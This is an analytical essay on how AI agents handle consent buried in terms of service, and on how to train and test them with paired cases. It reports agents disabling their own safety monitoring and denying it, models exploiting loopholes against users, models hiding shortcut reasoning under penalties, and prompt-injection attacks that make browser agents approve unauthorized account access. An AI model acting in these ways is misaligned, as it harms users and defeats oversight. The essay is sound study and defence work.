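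The company running the agent loses a simple rule, because estimating what each user would reject is much more complicated than checking whether the terms allow an action. It can recover some of that simplicity by publishing a list of actions that its agent always asks about, modelled on the rules for powers of attorney. Like a good travel agency with its staff, the company still can't fully predict how its agent will handle a fare for a particular traveller.

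It is harder to handle a user who approves the non-refundable fare, cancels the trip and then says they would never have agreed. If the service always believed such claims, users could take the $40 saving when they travelled and demand $500 when they didn't. The service therefore needs to record the description the user saw, the alternatives on offer and the user's answer. A record such as "non-refundable, $40 cheaper, user chose this" should normally settle the dispute, but "User approved action 37" should not, because the user may have been clicking through a long series of prompts.

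If the agent acted without asking, it should have recorded its reasons beforehand, such as the user's instruction to take the cheapest fare. The service can then judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. It will sometimes refund a customer who is lying or misremembering, but it can limit that cost by asking a clear question whenever the loss would be large.

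## Training agents to follow the purpose of consent

A booking service can tell its agent to ask about fares and record the answers. How a developer trained the underlying model largely determines whether the agent follows this instruction when a checkout page offers a travel club. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. These documents are general, so a designer has to work out what they imply for a clause about offers.

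### What the developers' rules imply

Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith). *Claude's Constitution* says a model should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. An agent looking for a flight under $600 would be too literal if it booked one with an overnight stop when a direct flight cost the same, and too liberal if it decided the user needed a travel club.

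Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also tells Claude to treat instructions in web pages, emails and other documents "as information rather than as commands". So an airline's page can tell the agent that a fare comes with a club trial, but it can't authorize the trial. Claude should also be more wary of an unverified message claiming to come from an operator if it unlocks behaviour than if it asks for extra caution. By the same reasoning, an agent should accept a provider's promises more readily than the permissions the provider writes for itself.

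Operators can restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow odd instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason. But operators can't direct it to "work against users’ basic interests" or use it to break consumer protection law. A US travel site that told Claude to enrol every customer in the club would probably break that law, given the rules on subscriptions. An instruction to accept a $12 seat fee is harder to classify, because the fee hardly affects anyone's basic interests and a new employee might take the instruction for ordinary company policy.

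Anthropic's rules on conflicts between operators and users don't mention terms that the user has accepted. The closest passage is about operators, who take on responsibility for how Claude is used on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. Like most consumer terms, that passage deals with responsibility rather than permission.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The latest version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to what people intend.

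An earlier version, which OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025, has a detailed section on how far an agent may act alone. Under that section, the agent and user should share a clear understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes the dates, a hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. The agent may not exceed the agreed limits even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, which would rule out the travel club even for someone who would save money by joining.

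The 2025 version also covers a situation similar to boilerplate, in which a user pastes in text without reading it carefully and misses instructions it contains. OpenAI's example is a productivity article with a hidden request to forward any emails that mention "SSN" (US social security number). The agent should ask before doing anything with serious consequences because of such text. Someone who accepts terms of service without reading them has also agreed to instructions they don't know about, but OpenAI doesn't extend the rule to that case.

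The 2026 version adds guidance on context, such as memories and earlier conversations. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't save a one-off request as a lasting preference. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed. The user's permission is still in force, but they probably weren't thinking of a new and possibly fraudulent account when they gave it.

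In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, and a new note that the model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. He regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as purchases and emails, from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. A provider might then argue that its customers overrode the rule when they accepted its terms, though it would be strange to call a click on an unread document an explicit override.

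#### Boilerplate in the operator's instructions

Boilerplate gains authority more easily through the operator's instructions. Under the 2025 version of the Spec, web page text has no authority by default, but a message from the business that built the product outranks one from the user. A booking service could copy its clause about offers into that message, perhaps as "Customers have agreed to join partner offers." The model would then receive the clause as an instruction that outranks the user's, although the user has learned nothing new.

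OpenAI gives these businesses broad latitude, partly because it expects competition to hurt any that restrict users too much. Competition is less reassuring in the travel club's case, because customers can't compare instructions they never see. OpenAI also bars its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, but that rule doesn't clearly cover a travel site's commission.

A developer could close this gap by training the model to treat a statement that "customers have agreed" as a claim about a document. The operator would still decide which products the agent can book and how it presents them, but the operator's instruction wouldn't count as the customer's own request for a recurring charge.

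#### Microsoft's draft

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal, a US education technology publication, reports that under the draft a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

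An agent that followed Microsoft's rule would leave a booking unfinished if the only way to complete it was to break a limit. To apply the rule to the travel club, the agent would still need to know whether the user's click to accept the terms counts as consent.

#### Rules and actual behaviour

Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A week before the Spec update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

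In earlier evaluations by OpenAI, the rate of compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are overall rates, so a model could score 87% and still mishandle every consent clause.

### How a document becomes behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict text. A rule affects its behaviour only if the rule is in its input or if training has changed its weights, the model's internal numbers. Developers typically combine three kinds of training.

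Training can start with documents that explain the principle, such as essays on why people skip terms, accounts of the surgeon who relied on Dolly Rogers's admission form, and stories in which an assistant handles a broad permission well. The model learns to predict this text as it did the rest of its training data. It may then be able to explain the principle clearly but still click "Join" at a checkout, because explaining the principle and making a booking are different tasks.

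Worked examples can teach an agent to follow the purpose of consent. Each one contains a request, a consent document, reasoning and an action, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce similar reasoning and actions. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for safety rules. A model received a prompt together with the relevant rules and wrote out how they applied before answering. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so it had to learn to recall the rules.

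In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task many times, perhaps on a simulated travel site, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model with a list of criteria, or a simple program that checks whether the simulated user's card has a new monthly charge.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes using Claude to write many kinds of training data, including text that explains the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, and rankings of possible answers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods for the values in its Model Spec and plans to share results later.

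### Do models learn the purpose or the wording?

Ordinary requests make it hard to tell whether a model follows the purpose of an instruction or just its wording, because both usually lead to the same action. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) distinguished the two in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by giving models a reason to misread the user.

In the first experiment, a model had a supply of objects, such as gold rings. Its instructions were to keep as many as possible but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". One ring arguably counts as "some", but almost anyone who asks for some rings wants more than one.

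Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Both models had correctly answered a separate question about whether the user wanted one object or more than one. They gave away a single object even when they had 10,000, and the price of the objects made little difference.

Another experiment used ambiguous tax laws and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C". One law might set a tax rate for someone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". Whether an unmarried donor in New York meets this condition depends on how the words are grouped. The researchers ran each case twice, swapping the two rates the second time, so that a model that always read the rule the same way would get an average result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B were among the models more inclined to switch to whichever reading gave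 the better result.

These models are now old, the researchers had given them a goal that conflicted with the user's, and some models didn't exploit the loopholes at all. But a travel site that asks its agent to increase club memberships creates the same kind of conflict, with the loophole in the word "offers" instead of "some". The experiment also suggests that training should concentrate on getting models to act on what they understand. Llama and Gemini already knew what the user meant, so teaching them to understand requests better would have achieved little.

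#### Letter and spirit in law

Lawyers have long argued about whether to follow a rule's wording or its purpose. In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., has nodded off sitting upright. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first man has broken the rule as worded, but the rule is presumably meant to stop people using the station as a bedroom, which better describes the second.

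*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) tested how people judge conflicts between a rule's text and its purpose. Both affected whether participants thought someone had broken the rule, and the text had the stronger effect. Participants became more literal in conditions that encouraged careful analysis. This matters for collecting human judgments to train an agent, because people who study a clause closely may judge its wording when the designer wanted to know what they would accept.

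A language model used in place of those people may understate how much their answers vary. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2024) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models. Even when a model's answers closely tracked people's, it tended to exaggerate the patterns in them, partly because its answers varied less. If 40% of travellers would refuse a non-refundable fare, a model standing in for them might report that nearly everyone would accept it, and the agent would then never learn to ask before booking one.

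### Do reasons work better than bare rules?

Anthropic tries to explain the rules it gives Claude. Askell and Carlsmith argue that judgment plus a few well-understood rules tends to generalize better than unexplained constraints. In their example, a model learns to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the person. The model might then learn to see itself as a system that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the user.

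A developer might train an agent to find a supporting clause in the consent document before every purchase, hoping to make it careful. The agent could instead become very good at finding clauses and learn that its job is to protect the provider.

Research on *emergent misalignment* offers some indirect support. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was insecure in both cases, so the reason for providing it affected what the model learned. But the experiment didn't compare a rule given with an explanation to one given without.

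In a more relevant study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests unlike the training, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model recognized more often that it was being tested.

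More detailed principles can still help. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) found that one broad principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, discouraged several harmful tendencies, but that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

None of these experiments was about consent, so they only moderately support teaching agents why terms aren't permission. Askell and Carlsmith also accept that plain rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of, and they favour such rules where mistakes would have severe consequences. A designer could use a plain rule for a few actions, such as "never start a recurring charge that the user hasn't approved", and teach the reasons behind everything else. A travel club costs each customer little, but an agent can make the same mistake with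 a million customers before anyone notices.

### A proposal for paired training cases

The training data proposed here is built from pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same consent document, request and possible action, but the user would welcome the action in one case and refuse it in the other.

| Wording of the terms | Action | The user would welcome it | The user would refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
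| "Accept third-party terms" | Buy a non-refundable fare that saves $40 | Flying to a wedding next week | Calendar says "if visa arrives" |
| "Share data with partners" | Give the airline a phone number | Wants text messages about delays | Has asked for contact by email only |
| "Enrol you in offers" | Join a club for $15 a month | Asked the agent to find a club like this | Has just cancelled three subscriptions |
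| "Enrol you in offers" | Open a free loyalty account | Collects this airline's points | Closed an account there after a data leak |

An agent that looks only at the terms will do the same thing in both halves of a pair, so it can't get both right. If a pair counts only when both halves are correct, that agent scores zero, while one that chooses at random between acting and declining scores 25% on average. The loophole study used a similar method when it swapped the rates in its tax cases.

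Pairs like these have worked in simpler tasks. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton (2020) had people edit film reviews just enough to make positive ones negative and vice versa. Programs trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited versions, but those trained on both did well on both, apparently because they could no longer rely on words that merely tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Booking a trip is much more complicated than classifying a review, so the same benefit isn't certain.

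#### Labelling the cases

The labels should come from people who read a plain description of the action, such as "This signs you up for a club that costs $15 a month. Would you say yes?" They should also see the user's circumstances but not the terms, because the signed contract may influence their answers, as it seemed to with Kevin's credit card and William's payment plan. The agent does see the terms during training, because it has to learn not to give them too much weight.

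Asking real customers about their own trips before the agent acts would be even better, because someone who only imagines a delayed visa may underestimate how much losing $500 would hurt.

When labellers disagree, the developer should keep the percentage who gave each answer. Using only the majority answer would treat a fare that 40% of people would refuse as one that everyone wants, and would remove most of the cases in which the agent should ask. With the earlier fare figures, asking is the best choice when the chance of rejection is between about 0.5% and 44%. But if 20 people label a case that 40% of travellers would refuse, the share of labellers who refuse will often be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Training should therefore accept both asking and declining as correct when the measured share is near 44%.

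#### Avoiding new shortcuts

Paired examples keep the agent from learning one shortcut, but poorly chosen examples can teach it others. If every refused action in the data costs money, the agent may learn to refuse anything with a price, so the table includes a paid club that the user wants and a free account that the user doesn't. The clues to what the user wants should also vary, because an agent trained only on the phrase "no subscriptions" may miss the clue when a user complains about a gym membership they can't get out of.

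The developer also needs training cases in which the terms change but the user's wishes stay the same, so that a provider gains nothing by adding a sentence to its terms. If the user wants only a flight, the agent should decline the travel club whether the clause mentions "offers", names "paid travel clubs" or is missing altogether.

An agent trained only on such cases might learn to ignore documents altogether, which would also be a mistake. In some cases, the right action should therefore depend on a limit in the document, such as a promise never to give partners the user's travel history. In others, the user should have discussed a term with the agent, perhaps by saying, "I chose this service because it picks my seats for me," so that the document is some evidence of what that user wants.

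Developers should keep some areas of life out of the training data entirely so that they can test the agent on them. For example, a developer could train the agent on flights and hotels, then test it on phone contracts or medical appointments. Success there would be better evidence that the agent has learned the purpose of consent and not just facts about travel.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to this data. An example in which the agent refuses to buy a $5,000 timeshare teaches little. The loyalty account and non-refundable fare examples are much more useful because a small difference in the user's circumstances changes the answer.

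### How the training can go wrong

#### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ from what the user wants. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval in two tasks, writing programs and answering questions about long texts. People with limited time approved more of the answers after training, but the answers weren't more accurate. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

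A booking agent could learn to write a warm message about how carefully it considered the user's preferences while still making the same bad purchases. The grader should check the simulated user's bank account, bookings and shared data before it reads the message. A grader that can see the terms may also give too much weight to a quotation from them. It should use the labels, which came from people who hadn't read the terms, to decide whether the action was welcome.

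The agent may also behave well only when a site looks like a test. Under the 2026 Model Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Training on realistic sites makes this behavior easier to learn.

#### Asking about everything

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a welcome action, subtracts 5 for an unwelcome one and gives 0 for declining. If *p* is the chance that the user would reject the action, acting earns 1 − 6*p* on average. Asking earns 1 − *p* on average if questions carry no penalty and the simulated user answers each one carefully. Asking is then never worse than acting, so the agent learns to ask about everything, including the email address.

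A small penalty for each question fixes this. If the penalty is 0.2 points, the agent should act when *p* is below 0.04, ask when it is between 0.04 and 0.8, and decline when it is above 0.8. Using the earlier estimates, the agent would give the airline the email address, ask about the fare and decline the club.

The simulated user should also approve some requests without considering them, as real users do when an agent asks too often. Anthropic lists needless check-ins among Claude's possible faults, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that confirming trivial actions could train users to approve everything.

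#### Guessing too freely

Paired cases reward an agent for noticing small clues, which could make it overconfident. For example, it might learn that frequent flyers often like travel clubs and enrol a user who flies often but has never mentioned them. This is the opposite mistake to relying on boilerplate, but the user is charged the same $15.

In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can mention something the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user wants as "a decision the user has already made".

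The training data can include the same rule. A calendar entry about a visa is enough reason to hold back from a non-refundable fare, because a wrong guess means only an unneeded question or a $40 loss, but a history of weekly flights isn't enough reason to start a monthly charge. For recurring payments and other actions that need an express grant, the developer should label a case "act" only if the user asked for the action in their own words. If the agent has only a strong hunch, the label should be "ask" or "decline and mention it".

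#### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a developer penalizes bad reasons during training, such as "The user won't like this, but the terms allow it", the agent may learn to leave out the reason and still take the action.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Baker and colleagues (2025) had found something similar at OpenAI when they penalized a coding model for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intentions.

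It is safer to score only the agent's actions and not its private reasoning, as Guan and colleagues did when they hid the reasoning from their grader during reinforcement learning. The developer can still read the reasoning. In the loophole experiments, models that exploited an ambiguity often wrote openly about it and about the conflict between their goal and the user's. A developer who finds a booking agent reasoning that "offers" could technically include a paid club knows that the training isn't working and can add more cases like that one.

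## Testing an agent, and what tests have found

A developer can't assume that an agent's written reasoning is complete or candid, so the main evidence has to be what the agent does. A single booking is weak evidence, because an agent that declines the travel club may have understood that the user wouldn't want it, or it may decline anything that costs money.

### A paired test

A tester can separate these explanations with pairs of cases that have the same document and action and differ only in whether the user would accept the action. These pairs resemble those proposed for training, but they must be new to the agent.

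Suppose the agent is booking the flight for under $600, the terms let it accept offers for the user, and the checkout page sells travel insurance for $12. In one half of the pair, the user mentioned earlier that they lost a whole fare last year because they had no insurance, and in the other half, that their credit card already includes travel insurance. Both messages contain the word "insurance", so the agent can't pass by reacting to the word alone. The tester runs each half in a separate session and checks whether the agent bought the policy.

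*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of control to study misleading charts. Both versions of a task have the same workflow, available actions and hidden scoring, and only the chart differs. If the agent consistently acts differently across the two versions, the chart is the likely cause.

The table gives results for three invented agents, each tested on 100 pairs.

| Agent | Acts when welcome | Acts when unwelcome | Difference | Pairs with both halves right |
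|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relies on wording | 90 | 85 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| Attends to purpose | 90 | 10 | 80 | 80 to 90 |
| Too cautious | 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 to 20 |

A test with only welcome actions couldn't distinguish the agent that relies on wording from the one that attends to purpose, because both act in 90 of those cases. The difference in how often an agent acts between the two halves of the test shows how much the user's wishes affect its actions. Interpreting that difference also requires the rates themselves, since the overcautious agent has a small difference too, but only because it rarely acts.

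The last column gives ranges because the totals don't show which pairs the actions came from. The agent that relies on wording may have acted in both halves of as many as 85 pairs, leaving 5 pairs right, or as few as 75, leaving 15. Testers should therefore record the results for each pair.

Those records also help show whether a small difference could be due to chance. Results of 90 and 85 would be the strongest evidence of an effect if the agent treated the two halves differently in only five pairs and got all five right. Even then, if the user's wishes had no effect, all five pairs would differ in the same direction about one time in 16. The 5-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the user's wishes affect what the agent does, whereas chance is very unlikely to produce an 80-point difference.

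The tester should count questions separately, because an agent that asks "Do you want insurance for $12?" in both halves of a pair hasn't overstepped but has ignored an answer the user had more or less given. Some pairs should also have clues too weak to settle the matter, so that asking is the right choice.

The tester should also do the reverse, as in training, and rewrite the clause while the user's wish stays the same.

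### Cookie banners

Some of the published experiments closest to a paired test concern cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website and its partners track them. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials on mock websites where a banner blocked the page, varying the model, the task, the banner's design and the agent's instructions.

With no instruction about privacy, the six models, all now old, accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they made an explicit choice. When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4%. The instruction lowered acceptance by 70 percentage points, but its effect varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 88.1% to 1.8%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 98.0% to 46.7%.

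The banner's design also affected how often agents accepted. Among agents instructed to deny, the acceptance rate was 5.2% on a plain banner, 37.3% on one with pre-ticked boxes, and 46.7% on one with no option to decline. In the last case, an agent may have been unable to continue without accepting, but it could have stopped and told the user.

This is not quite a paired test, because a user who says nothing about cookies may still not want them. The instruction also told the agent exactly what to do, whereas real users mostly only hint at what they want. The results are therefore better evidence of how well agents follow explicit instructions than of how well they infer a user's wishes.

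In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues tested eight commercial products by asking each to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. The cookie banner's accept and deny buttons were equally accessible. Four products accepted all cookies in at least one of three page layouts, usually when the site showed only the banner until the agent chose. Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner and asked what to do.

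One version of a product called Browser Use accepted every banner because it came with a browser extension that does so automatically. The language model didn't make the decision, so a tester who examined only the model would have missed the problem.

A banner's appearance can also affect an agent's choice, even when the user's wishes stay the same. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies in every trial with an ordinary banner, including one at the foot of the page that they could have ignored. GPT-4o ignored the footer banner but accepted in 8 of 10 trials when the banner blocked the page. None of the three accepted a banner with sensational, contradictory language, and none opened the detailed settings on any banner. If current agents still behave this way, they may be more likely to accept calmly worded boilerplate than a crude trick.

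Some tests don't record which consent option the agent chose. The automated judge that *BrowserArena* (2025) uses for pop-ups checks whether the agent closed the banner and finished its task, so an agent that accepted all tracking would get the same score as one that refused it.

### Pages designed to steer the agent

A cookie banner can push visitors towards a particular choice. Designers call manipulative page designs *dark patterns*. An example is a checkout page with expensive delivery already selected. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) has 700 tasks with such patterns, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones.

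On the generated sites, the patterns steered agents to the designer's preferred outcome in about 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. Neither agents nor people reached that outcome on matching pages without the patterns, which is strong evidence that the design caused it. Hidden charges and preselected extras, the type closest to the travel club, worked on people 54.5% of the time, much more often than the patterns did overall. They worked on agents between 50% and 86% of the time.

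Larger models and those that reasoned longer tended to be more susceptible, although the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that more reasoning alone is unlikely to help and can make some nudges more effective. It recommends checking consequential actions against the task's stated criteria before the agent carries them out.

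In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), prompts telling agents to avoid dark patterns reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

#### Ordinary permission screens

An agent can grant broader permissions than a task needs even when nobody is trying to trick it. In *Visual Authority Drift* (November 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three models on permission screens for tasks involving photos, files, location and shopping. The screens offered a narrow permission that was enough for the task, a broader one, and refusal. The researchers varied which option the screen highlighted or preselected.

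On neutral screens, the models chose the narrow permission in 72% to 88% of attempts. When the screen highlighted and preselected the broader permission, they chose the narrow one in only 12% to 40% of attempts, but still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks. A developer who measured only completed tasks would therefore have seen almost nothing wrong. GPT6-Luna, the best of the three, fell from 88% to 40%.

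The researchers also tested screens that favoured refusal. When these highlighted and preselected refusal, Qwen3.5-9B completed half its tasks, compared with 92% on neutral screens. A safe default can therefore make an agent less useful if the agent accepts whatever is preselected.

Wang and colleagues propose a second check by a model that reads the options as text and never sees the screen. If it disagrees with the agent, both reconsider, and the checker makes the final choice. On the screens with the strongest pressure toward broad permissions, this raised the share of correct choices to between 96% and 100%. GPT6-Luna did almost as well just by checking its own choice. But when a task required two permissions at once, the smaller Qwen model failed every time on those screens, even with the checker.

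### Approvals the user never gave

Sometimes neither the user nor the website's owner wants the agent to approve something. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) examined agents using a browser where the user was already signed in. An outsider had added misleading text to a page the agent had to read.

In one scenario, the user wanted only a summary of the page, and the attack was meant to make the agent approve another company's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup work, and the attack was meant to make it register an outside web address to receive the account's billing data. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and with no defence, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 attack runs.

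Hossen then explicitly instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access. The approval still went through in 7 of 10 attacks.

A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the task authorized, including the company and account or the web address. The agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service rejected it every time. Like a seller's check of a signed payment mandate, this check limits the damage from an agent's mistake but doesn't make the agent better at judging permission.

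The study also included three kinds of control runs:

| Control | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | The user's task asked for the action | The action went through in all 73 runs with the check |
| Near-miss | The task named one account and the page requested another | Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service stopped it. GPT-5.5 tried in none of 8 |
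| Benign | The page had no misleading text | No agent sent a request in any of 92 runs |

The authorized runs show that the service wasn't rejecting everything, and the benign runs show that agents didn't approve access without the misleading text. The near-miss runs are the closest to a paired test because they used the same pages as the authorized runs but changed which account the user had named. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and explained in its reports why it hadn't approved the request.

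In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent still advised the user in its final report to approve the access. If the user follows that advice, the attack succeeds through the user's own click. A booking agent that asks before every action could pass on a misleading offer in the same way, so its questions should separate what a page claims from what the user requested.

#### What the samples support

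Seven successes in 10 runs give a standard 95% interval of roughly 40% to 89% for the true success rate. Hossen's more conservative method gives 35% to 93%. With either range, a developer shouldn't rely on the instruction alone.

The data are much less informative about how much the instruction helped. The attack succeeded in 10 of 10 comparable runs without the instruction, and in 7 with it. If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five.

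A result of 73 out of 73 suggests a true rate above about 95% for the cases tested, but the runs repeated a few fixed pages and tasks, so they don't cover 73 different situations. In separate runs, another version of the misleading text worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 attempts and on an earlier OpenAI model in none. Because repeating a test doesn't show how results vary across situations, running 100 different insurance pairs once each would be much more informative than running one pair 100 times.

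#### How this differs from relying on boilerplate

In both manipulated approval and reliance on boilerplate, an agent treats someone else's text as the user's decision. But in Hossen's attacks, the text came from an outsider and the user had agreed to nothing, whereas the travel club's clause comes from the service that runs the agent, and the user did accept the document.

A defence against one may therefore fail against the other. An agent that rejects a claim on a web page may still accept it in the operator's instructions. A check at the service would also allow the club if the provider filled in the list of authorized actions from its own terms.

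Hossen's setup scenario is closer to boilerplate than the summary scenario, because the user had delegated a general kind of work and someone else supplied the detail that mattered, much as a provider might decide that "offers" includes a paid club. Agents can also interpret a permission too broadly without an outsider's help. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

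### Permissions that outlive their context

An approval that a user understood and meant can still cause trouble later. Many coding agents store approvals so that they don't have to ask again. If someone approves a command in their own project, the agent may run it without asking in a stranger's project, where the same command can be harmful.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in September in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026). They simulated agents that had completed up to 64 harmless tasks and kept the approvals from them, then exposed the agents to 508 attack cases. The attack success rate was up to 35.1 percentage points higher than for agents with no stored approvals, depending on the model.

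The models didn't generally attempt harmful actions more often. GPT-4.1, for example, attempted one in 37% of cases with no history and in 41% after 64 tasks. But the share of attempts that went ahead without a new request for approval rose from zero to 99.5%. A test that measured only the model's choices would have found little difference, even though the user had lost nearly every chance to intervene.

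The simulation counts an attack as stopped whenever the agent has to ask for new approval. People approve most such requests, often without much thought, so fewer attacks would probably be stopped in real use.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three real coding agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, on 55 cases in which the circumstances had changed since the approval. Stored approvals raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points. How many later actions the approvals covered depended heavily on how each product stored them. After one harmless task, Goose's stored approvals covered every later action in the sample that would otherwise have required permission, while Codex's covered only 12% after 64 tasks.

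Attacks succeeded less often when permissions were narrower. For the four models most affected in the simulation, attacks succeeded in 11% to 35% of cases when an approval covered every use of a tool, but only 1% to 4% when it covered a single resource, such as one file. Limiting each approval to the current task reduced the rate to zero, but the user must then approve the same action again for every new task, which brings back the problem of too many prompts.

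A clause in the terms of service is worse than most stored approvals in these respects because it is broad, it has no expiry date, and the user accepted it before any of the tasks existed. A tester can adapt the paired test to look for this problem. Suppose a user tells a booking agent to add a checked bag to every flight during a work trip that their employer is paying for. Months later, with that instruction still in its memory, the agent books a weekend away for the same user. An agent that considers the purpose of the instruction should notice that the user is now paying and may not need a suitcase for two nights.

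### What would spoil a test

#### The agent recognizes the test

Hossen repeated the explicit-instruction experiment on pages that labelled the parties' roles and marked the misleading text as untrusted. The attack succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 on pages without these labels. If the page version had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the result is consistent with the model picking up cues from the labels.

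A travel site called "Test Airline", with a button marked "unwanted subscription", would probably also make an agent look better than it is. The tester should use believable names and prices, and mix the pairs with ordinary bookings in which nothing is in dispute. Otherwise, after several insurance offers, even a weak agent might work out what is being tested.

#### The labels are guesses

A paired test depends on knowing which actions the user would welcome, but most existing tests rely on guesses. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues base unwanted outcomes on "generalized user intentions". If the user asks for a bouquet and the page adds a vase, they count the vase as a failure. That is usually right, but some users would need the vase.

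Ukani and colleagues count accepting all cookies as a privacy problem without knowing what any particular user prefers. Wang and colleagues treat the narrowest sufficient permission as correct, although someone might prefer to share a whole photo album to avoid choosing pictures each time. These defaults are sensible for a security test but less suitable for testing whether an agent follows its own user's wishes, because an agent could score well by learning the researchers' defaults.

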